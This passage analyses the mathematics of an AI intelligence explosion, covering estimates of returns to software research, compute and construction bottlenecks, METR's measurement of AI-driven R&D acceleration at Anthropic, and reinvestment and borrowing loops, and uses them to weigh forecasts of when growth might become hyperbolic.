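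Ord points out that this models a labour explosion, because the AIs get cheaper to run but no smarter. He thinks it is something like a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on their own intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the same simplification can also overstate progress, because numbers can't always replace quality. If they could, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do. The objection weakens the case for an explosion driven by cheap copies but strengthens the case for one driven by better models.

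### Estimates of the returns to software research

Jones's equation suggests a way to measure the balance between λ and β before AI does the research. For A to grow at a steady relative rate, the gain from adding researchers must offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson call this ratio r, the returns to software research. (Ord uses r for what this report calls p.) The threshold for r is also one, because λ/β is above one exactly when λ − β is above zero.

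Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software, using the number of people publishing in each field as a measure of research effort. The table converts these estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them, into exponents. This assumes λ = 1, as in their worked examples, so p = 2 − 1/r. The last column also uses their assumption that the first doubling takes one month once AI has taken over the research.

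| Kind of software | r | Exponent p | Time from takeover to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, central estimate | 1.4 | 1.29 | 5.6 months |
| Computer vision, 5th percentile | 0.8 | 0.75 | no blow-up |
| Computer vision, 95th percentile | 2.4 | 1.58 | 3.0 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.38 | 4.4 months |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 | 16 months |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 | 2.6 months |
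| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 | no blow-up |

Computer vision is the closest of these to today's frontier AI, and its range includes both outcomes. The chess programs, logic solvers and linear programming mostly don't use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures savings in data instead of computing power.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r, before they account for limits on hardware, is 1 to 4. They reached this range partly by multiplying the estimates by up to two for improvements made after the main training run, and by up to two again for gains in capability. Adjusting upward for both is reasonable, but the size of the adjustments is mostly a matter of judgment.

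These numbers are far more favourable to a blow-up than the figures for the wider economy. The research on the United States that Roodman cited implies a β of about 3.1, so with λ = 1, r is only 0.32. The argument for an explosion therefore holds only if AI software is, and remains, a much easier field than the average one.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives newer estimates of r, based on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three subfields of AI. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Pachocki. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third interval excludes a fizzle (r of 1 or less).

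Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p = 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. On that basis, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months and becomes infinitely fast two months later. They interpret the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

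A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.6. In Jones's equation, λ is normally 1 or less, on the assumption that researchers get in each other's way. The next table varies λ but keeps Chan and colleagues' ratio of λ to β. The time left comes from the usual formula, first with today's rate of software progress and then with a rate equivalent to one doubling a month.

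| λ | β | Exponent p | Time left at today's rate | Time left at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months | 3.7 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 23 months | 5.2 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.17 | 39 months | 8.6 months |

All six times have the same r, so we can't choose between them using data that fix only the ratio. (The first is 17 months instead of 19 because the formula treats 4.5 months as the rate at the start, and growth speeds up during the first doubling.) Choosing between the last two columns also means guessing about a workforce that doesn't exist yet. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computing power could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need as much computing power as today's. Nobody knows how much faster research would go with 20 million researchers than with a few thousand.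 Every row counts time from when AI does all the research, and that date needs a separate forecast.

Even exact values of λ and β wouldn't give an exact date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements as arriving at random, but more often as the software gets better. With p = 1.39 and improvements of 10% each, the standard deviation of the blow-up time is about 14% of the expected time left, however close the blow-up gets.

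Li and colleagues also calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell acceleration from steady growth. With the same numbers and a 5% chance of error either way, the answer is about 29. By then the software is about 15 times better, and about two-thirds of the expected time to the blow-up has passed. This assumes an ideal observer who sees every improvement and knows the starting pace. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

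The exponent must also fall at some point, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson think software can improve a lot before then. They estimate that a human brain does about 10^24 operations while growing up, about a hundredth of what the largest AI systems used for training in early 2025. If software progress followed p = 1.39 through a hundredfold improvement and then stopped, the blow-up would never happen, even though progress would be six times as fast by the end and 83% of the time to the blow-up would have passed.

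### Whether more researchers can make up for limited compute

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them might be waiting for results. The historical estimates of r can't show whether this would happen, because computing power was growing quickly throughout the period they cover. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in those estimates may have come from larger experiments.

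The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. The dispute is therefore about whether experiments can stay the same size while frontier models grow.

This can go into the equation. Suppose experiments are the only limit on progress, and that the size of a useful experiment grows as A^s. The number of experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run then grows as A^(1 − s), and

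p = 1 + λ(1 − s) − β

where λ is now the return to running more experiments at once. If s is zero, this is the original exponent. If s is one, the efficiency gains cancel out and the exponent is 1 − β, as it was with a fixed number of human researchers. With Chan and colleagues' averages, p drops to one when s is 0.28. In other words, the blow-up disappears if each doubling in efficiency makes useful experiments more than about 21% larger.

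Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the extreme case, in which experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Citing a 2025 paper by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, they say the limited data rule out a software-only explosion in that case. They call the evidence on whether experiments have to grow "mixed".

Some evidence favours small experiments. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and work more on methods that need little compute, such as prompting. The best evidence against relying on small experiments is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs is large at high compute but fairly small at low compute, so a laboratory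 limited to small experiments might have overlooked it.

Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. With λ = 1, that gives an exponent between 0 and 1.5, which covers outcomes from linear growth to a blow-up within months, so the measurements do little to settle which to expect. Forethought, the research group that published their report, estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself.

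Besides compute, the tasks that AI still does badly, such as choosing which questions to study, could limit progress. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Higher output also funds more research in that simulation, so it doesn't test the effect of software alone.

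### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI already does a good deal of the work in AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work done by AI without close human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's mid-August figure of 3.1 days of agent running time per human working day. They point out that neither activity nor running time measures how much research gets done.

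METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI use speeds up AI progress. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

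Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

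METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, partly because training compute hadn't grown fast enough to explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the researchers as confident about the compute point. They also thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's acceleration at that time.

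The 80% figure is much weaker than the estimate of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. But METR saw the evidence, and Anthropic didn't pay for the work, though it supplied free use of its models. So this is the best available sign that the loop has begun, but it is still one team's judgment about one company.

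The speed-up can be converted into a date, but the result deserves little weight because it again rests on only two growth rates. Suppose software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months at the old pace and each doubling adds the same number of points to the index. Between the midpoints of the two periods, efficiency then grew about 25-fold while its growth rate rose 1.9-fold, which gives an exponent of 1.20 and a blow-up in September 2027. METR's lowest estimate of the speed-up, 1.1-fold, gives an exponent of 1.04 and a date of 2039. Its highest, 2.9-fold, gives an exponent of 1.26 and a date of about January 2027.

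Faster progress also doesn't show by itself that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing while METR measured the company's progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress would keep accelerating if compute and human labour stopped growing. Their condition is a general form of p > 1. They multiply the strengths of the links along each route by which better software speeds up software progress, and the sum of these products must be above one. This sum is the exponent at that moment, and it can change as bottlenecks appear.

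They estimate that the total passes one when each extra point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough calculation, based on engineers' reports of their own speed, which can be badly wrong, puts the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. So the loop was too weak in September to sustain acceleration on its own, though they think it has been getting stronger.

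### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach particular abilities, not when a curve reaches infinity. Its main model estimates how much effective compute it would take to build an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model then simulates the growth of effective compute, including the extra growth from AI's help with research.

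The original model set the requirement for an automated coder with METR's time horizon, so its forecast depended on a judgment about how long a horizon was enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo cut the required horizon, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because a new Claude model impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months if the trend stays exponential. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, with the rest of the shift coming from new data and a faster estimated trend.

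By August they had concluded that the method had "huge weaknesses", one being that perhaps no finite time horizon was the right threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. They preferred the second. It takes the speed-up minus one, estimates how long that takes to double, and extends the trend to the level they expect of an automated coder. This replaces one uncertain threshold with another, but the new one is at least closer to what they want to predict.

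The November forecast starts from METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret the report as showing that AI speeds up progress to 1.7 times its rate without AI. They get this figure by counting 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's index estimate, or about 0.7. Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

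They then used several methods to estimate when the "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to study) | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential trend in reported gains in staff productivity | mid-2028 |
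| Trend in the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Trend in the research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | during 2027 |
| Main model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

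The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their forecasts don't depend on the exponent p being above one. A straight line through recent progress already reaches the milestone in 2027. That makes the forecast more robust than a blow-up date, which would disappear if p were slightly lower. But if the forecast comes true, that won't show whether p is above one.

The earliest date depends most on assumptions. The project's own model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up such a low probability that almost none of its runs match one, so the February median comes from a few extreme runs. Requiring those runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes the date later. Selecting the model's fastest runs won't correct it if the fault is in its structure, and Lifland and colleagues say their analysis of why the model was wrong is highly preliminary.

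Any error in METR's estimate also carries over into that date. If Lifland and colleagues had started from METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers and still attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, the speed-up due to AI would have been 1.3. Requiring the model to match that figure would have favoured slower runs.

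## Reinvested revenue and the time it takes to build data centres

The software loop runs on a fixed stock of chips. A company can also spend its AI revenue on more chips, which earn more revenue, and this capital loop could continue even if AI research stopped.

Let K be the value of a company's chips and data centres. Suppose they earn aK^θ a year after running costs, the company reinvests a share s of that, and a fraction δ of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Then

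dK/dt = s a K^θ − δK

When θ is 1, dividing by K gives a relative growth rate of sa − δ, which doesn't depend on K. A company that earns 60 cents a year on each dollar of equipment, reinvests all its earnings and loses a quarter of its equipment each year grows at a relative rate of 0.35 a year, whether it owns $1 billion of chips or $1 trillion. So with constant returns, reinvestment gives exponential growth however profitable AI is.

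A blow-up requires earnings per dollar to rise as K grows. If ten times as many chips earn 12.6 times as much, θ is 1.1 and K reaches infinity on a finite date, provided the company initially earns more than it loses to wear. If they earn only 7.9 times as much, θ is 0.9 and growth slows. When wear is small, θ is the exponent p.

### Where increasing returns could come from

An economy that doubles its machines but not its workers usually less than doubles its output. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider AI that can do the workers' jobs. Investment can then expand the workforce too, which brings θ close to 1. If some of the investment pays for research, technology improves and output more than doubles.

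In their model, output is AK^θ, and technology A follows the same kind of research equation as AI software did in the previous section. Growth is hyperbolic if

r + θ > 1

where r is again the returns to research. (They use other letters.) The software loop needs r above one by itself, and the figure for the American economy is only 0.32. With capital in the loop, that figure is enough as long as θ is above 0.68. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research, the exponent for output approaches 2 − 1/(r + θ), which is 1.24 when θ is 1.

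The result is sensitive to inputs that investment can't expand, such as land and minerals. If they accounted for a third of output, θ would be 0.67 and the exponent would fall just below one.

Erdil and Besiroglu also work through a case without research, where returns are constant. They call growth explosive when world output passes 130% of its previous peak within a year. They estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess that the brain does 10^15 operations a second. Explosive growth then requires the world to invest a fifth of its income, or two-fifths if equipment wears out at 30% a year. Real countries have reached both investment rates. But 30% annual growth is still exponential, doubling output every 2.6 years.

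In the constant-returns model, cheaper chips would speed up growth, because the growth rate is proportional to the cost of an AI worker raised to the power −0.7. If chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year for reasons outside the reinvestment loop, the growth rate would rise by about a third every year. Output would then grow roughly as a double exponential, so it would still not become infinite at any finite date.

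Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They think regulation or unforeseen bottlenecks could prevent it.

### Eight months from human-level AI

The most direct use of the growth equation on AI investment is *Hyperbolic takeoff*, which Erdil wrote in 2022. Let x be the yearly output of AI systems and f the yearly spending on improving them, both as fractions of world output at the time. While humans do the work,

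dx/dt = k f^p

Once AI can replace them, its own output adds to the effort, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = k (x + f)^p

Erdil took the exponent from Roodman's fit to world output, rounded it to 1.5, and estimated k from AI revenue and investment. AI revenue rose from about $50 billion in 2021 to $60 billion in 2022, an increase equal to 10^−4 of world output. Investment was about $100 billion, or 10^−3 of world output. Dividing 10^−4 by (10^−3)^1.5 gives a k of about 3.

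If human-level AI arrived today and the world spent its entire output on improving it, x would start at 1 and the time left would be 1/(0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. World output would double in the first 70 days.

The essay's data cannot determine the exponent, because they contain only one growth rate at one level of spending. But the calculation uses the exponent to extrapolate from a thousandth of world output to all of it. The table shows the results for other exponents, with the same revenue and investment figures.

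| Exponent p | k | Time from human-level AI to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | never |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 50 years |
| 1.25 | 0.56 | 7 years |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 19 months |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 7.6 months |
| 1.6 | 6.3 | 3.2 months |
| 2 | 100 | 4 days |

Erdil gave the exponent a standard deviation of 0.1, and that uncertainty alone makes the answer range from 3 to 19 months. There is also no particular reason why an exponent estimated from twelve thousand years of farming and industry should apply to AI. Erdil could take p from a much slower system because it has no units, but that isn't evidence that the two systems have the same exponent.

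The cost data are weak too. The revenue figure came from Gartner's count of all AI software, which was growing by about $7 billion a year. Erdil rounded this up to $10 billion, and without the rounding the eight-month estimate becomes ten or eleven months. The investment figure also covers AI companies of every kind, whereas Erdil estimated that developers spent only $1 billion to $10 billion on training large models in 2021. If investment were $10 billion and revenue growth stayed the same, the blow-up would come in a week. Most of the revenue didn't come from large models, so that comparison would be unfair, but it shows how sensitive the estimate is to whether revenue and investment are counted for the same activities.

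Even the estimate for large models is doubtful, because it multiplies the cost of each final training run by 10 to 100 to cover the work that preceded it. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models to predict how a large one would perform, then trained the large one once. A multiplier of two or three seems more realistic for computing costs, though researchers' pay would add to it.

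The same method gives a later date with 2026 figures. AI capex is now close to $1 trillion a year, or about 1% of world output. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $62 billion in the year to September. If revenue across the industry is rising by $100 billion a year, k is about 1 and the eight months increase to two years. To keep the figure at eight months, industry revenue would have to rise by about $300 billion a year.

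Erdil also doubted that the world could spend all its output on AI. A sudden increase in spending would mostly push up the prices of chips, power and skilled labour, so the practical limit is perhaps 10% to 20% of world output. Starting from that share, the original model gives 18 to 25 months, and the version with 2026 figures gives four and a half to six years. Erdil kept the eight-month figure by assuming that human-level AI would arrive only after the economy had doubled two or three times, between about 2060 and 2080.

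*Hyperbolic takeoff* also gives a median takeoff time of three months, from a simulation that treats every input as uncertain. The median world economy is 90 times its 2022 size when human-level AI arrives. With earlier arrival dates, closer to what forecasters on the site Metaculus expected, the median takeoff time is one year. In this model, later AI means a faster takeoff, because a richer world has more to spend on AI.

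The most useful part of the essay may be its treatment of partial automation. Erdil lets AI's share of the work, ρ, rise gradually from zero to one. Growth becomes hyperbolic only when ρ is above 1/p, or two-thirds if p is 1.5. Below that threshold, AI can add a lot to output, but the feedback loop is too weak to make output grow without bound in finite time.

### Borrowing and the cost of capital

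A company can spend more than it earns by raising money from outside. Jafari and colleagues add this to the capital equation:

dK/dt = sΠ + (1 − κ)F − δK − χ

Π is profit, F is new outside money per year, κ is the cost of that money, and χ is the cost of running and regulating AI. If F can't exceed a fixed multiple of capital, K, because lenders want assets behind their loans, and profit grows no faster than in proportion to K, then K grows exponentially at most. For example, if yearly profit is 20% of K, outside money is at most 50% of K and costs 10%, and a fifth of the equipment wears out each year, then K can't grow by more than 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.45, or 45%, a year.

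Jafari and colleagues list a positive cost of capital as one of the theorem's conditions, but it only lowers the ceiling on growth. With free borrowing, the limit in this example would be 0.5, so growth would still be exponential. The assumption about profit matters much more. It holds if each additional chip earns less than the one before, but it can fail if more capital also makes the AI better. The theorem therefore can't rule out the increasing returns that Erdil and Besiroglu get from research, but it shows that borrowing can't produce a blow-up unless profits would already produce one.

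Rising prices limit growth more strongly. In the model of Jafari and colleagues, the price of chips rises with the number ordered. If the price rises as the fourth root of orders, ten times the spending buys only 6.3 times as many chips. Suppose ten times as many chips would earn 16 times as much revenue, an exponent of 1.2. The higher price reduces that exponent to 0.96, which is below 1, so the blow-up disappears. New factories would eventually bring the price back down, so this limit depends on how quickly manufacturers can build them.

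Outside money already pays for much of the growth. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (凤凰网, 2026) divides the same count into about $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the amount a year earlier. The total isn't a measure of yearly investment, since some of Meta's leases last 30 years. It also includes items such as content licences and consumer hardware.

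Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it was negative in the third quarter at four of the five biggest spenders, including Alphabet and Meta, but not at Microsoft. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until 2028 and is relying partly on suppliers' credit and customers' advance payments, according to 凤凰网.

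These companies have raised s in the capital equation to more than one. Raising s can make spending accelerate for a while. If a company's operating cash grows 20% a year and the share it invests rises from 40% to 100% over three years, its capital spending grows 63% a year. Once the share stops rising, growth falls back to 20%. In a power law fitted to those three years, the rise in s would look like increasing returns.

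Anthropic depends even more on future growth. Nolan reports spending commitments of $895.4 billion, about 13 times its annualised revenue. Its adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, or roughly $10 billion a year. At that rate, profits would take almost 90 years to cover the commitments. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it isn't about to run out of money. But its purchases of computing power are based far more on what investors and suppliers expect it to earn than on what it has earned.

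That makes the loop fragile. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October because investors were worried about AI spending and a weak forecast from Intel. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

The growth equation treats feedback as instantaneous, as if a dollar earned today bought a chip that was running the same day. But the data centre has to be built first. Epoch AI puts the time to build one that draws a gigawatt at 2.1 years. That figure covers only American sites and runs from the first visible land clearing or construction until the site reaches one gigawatt, so it excludes planning and fundraising. The time between construction and operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's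 *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years.

Ord shows that such delays can rule out a blow-up in finite time. Let c be the level after some number of trips round the loop, and let each trip add f(c). If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips can finish before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so c is finite on every date, however fast f grows. A blow-up requires the trips to get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the gains must still add up to infinity.

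The next table compares the growth equation for p = 2 with a loop that follows the same rule but takes two years per trip. Both start at 1 and use k = 0.5 a year, so each two-year trip through the loop adds c².

| Year | Growth equation | Two-year loop | Doubling time over the last trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | infinite | 2 | 24 months |
| 4 | past the date | 6 | 15 months |
| 6 | past the date | 42 | 8.5 months |
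| 8 | past the date | 1,806 | 4.4 months |
| 10 | past the date | 3.3 million | 2.2 months |

Each trip around the loop always takes two years, so there is no finite takeoff date. Growth still accelerates enormously, with doubling times that shrink towards zero, and a forecaster who saw only those doubling times would probably fit a hyperbola and predict a date. This is why Ord wants AI companies to report their generation times.

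Ord gets the same result if growth is continuous but its speed depends on the level a fixed time earlier. With a two-year delay, for instance, the speed during the first two years depends only on levels from before the start. Those levels are finite, so c is still finite after two years. The same reasoning applies to each later two-year period.

Whether c blows up at a finite date depends more on how fast the trips shorten than on how much each one adds. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no blow-up even if every trip multiplies c by 2^c. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and c blows up even if the nth trip adds only 1/n.

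The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that would shorten quickly enough to imply a finite date. In this loop, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so if one doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

Solomonoff's version gives a finite date only if every step needed for a doubling speeds up with the computers. Suppose each doubling needs research, which takes two years at first and half as long each time after that, followed by construction, which always takes two years. The first four doublings then take 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25 years. Ten doublings take about 24 years, compared with just under four in Solomonoff's version, and growth approaches an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of two years.

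Lead times may be getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent chips almost at once, but needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands, two to three years for a very large data centre and four to five for a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year to the lead time, though Epoch AI says the effect could be much smaller. If successive tenfold increases took one, two, three and four years, compute would grow 10,000-fold in a decade, but its growth would be slower than exponential.

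Companies don't wait for one data centre to open before they start the next. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. To sustain that growth from its own earnings with a 2.1-year delay, the industry would have to pay for a stock ten times as large in each round of reinvestment, which would cost more than four times as much as the last round even with chips improving at their current rate. Borrowing lets it start construction before the earnings arrive. The delay therefore limits growth only to the extent that each round depends on results from the last, and lenders decide how far ahead of those results companies can build.

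AI could also speed up construction. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI says one to two years is more usual. If every data centre took 122 days and earned enough in that time to pay for another of the same size, compute would grow eightfold a year. That is faster than the world's stock has grown in recent years, but growth would still be exponential because the generation time would still have a minimum.

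Other feedback loops are much shorter. Ord's examples range from decades, for a successor to today's chip-printing machines, to seconds, for scaffolding software that an AI writes for itself. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. In the path he finds most plausible, growth starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens the loops. When the loops can't get any shorter, growth continues as a much faster exponential and finally levels off. A hyperbola might fit the accelerating part well, but the date when it reaches infinity would fall after the loops had stopped getting shorter.
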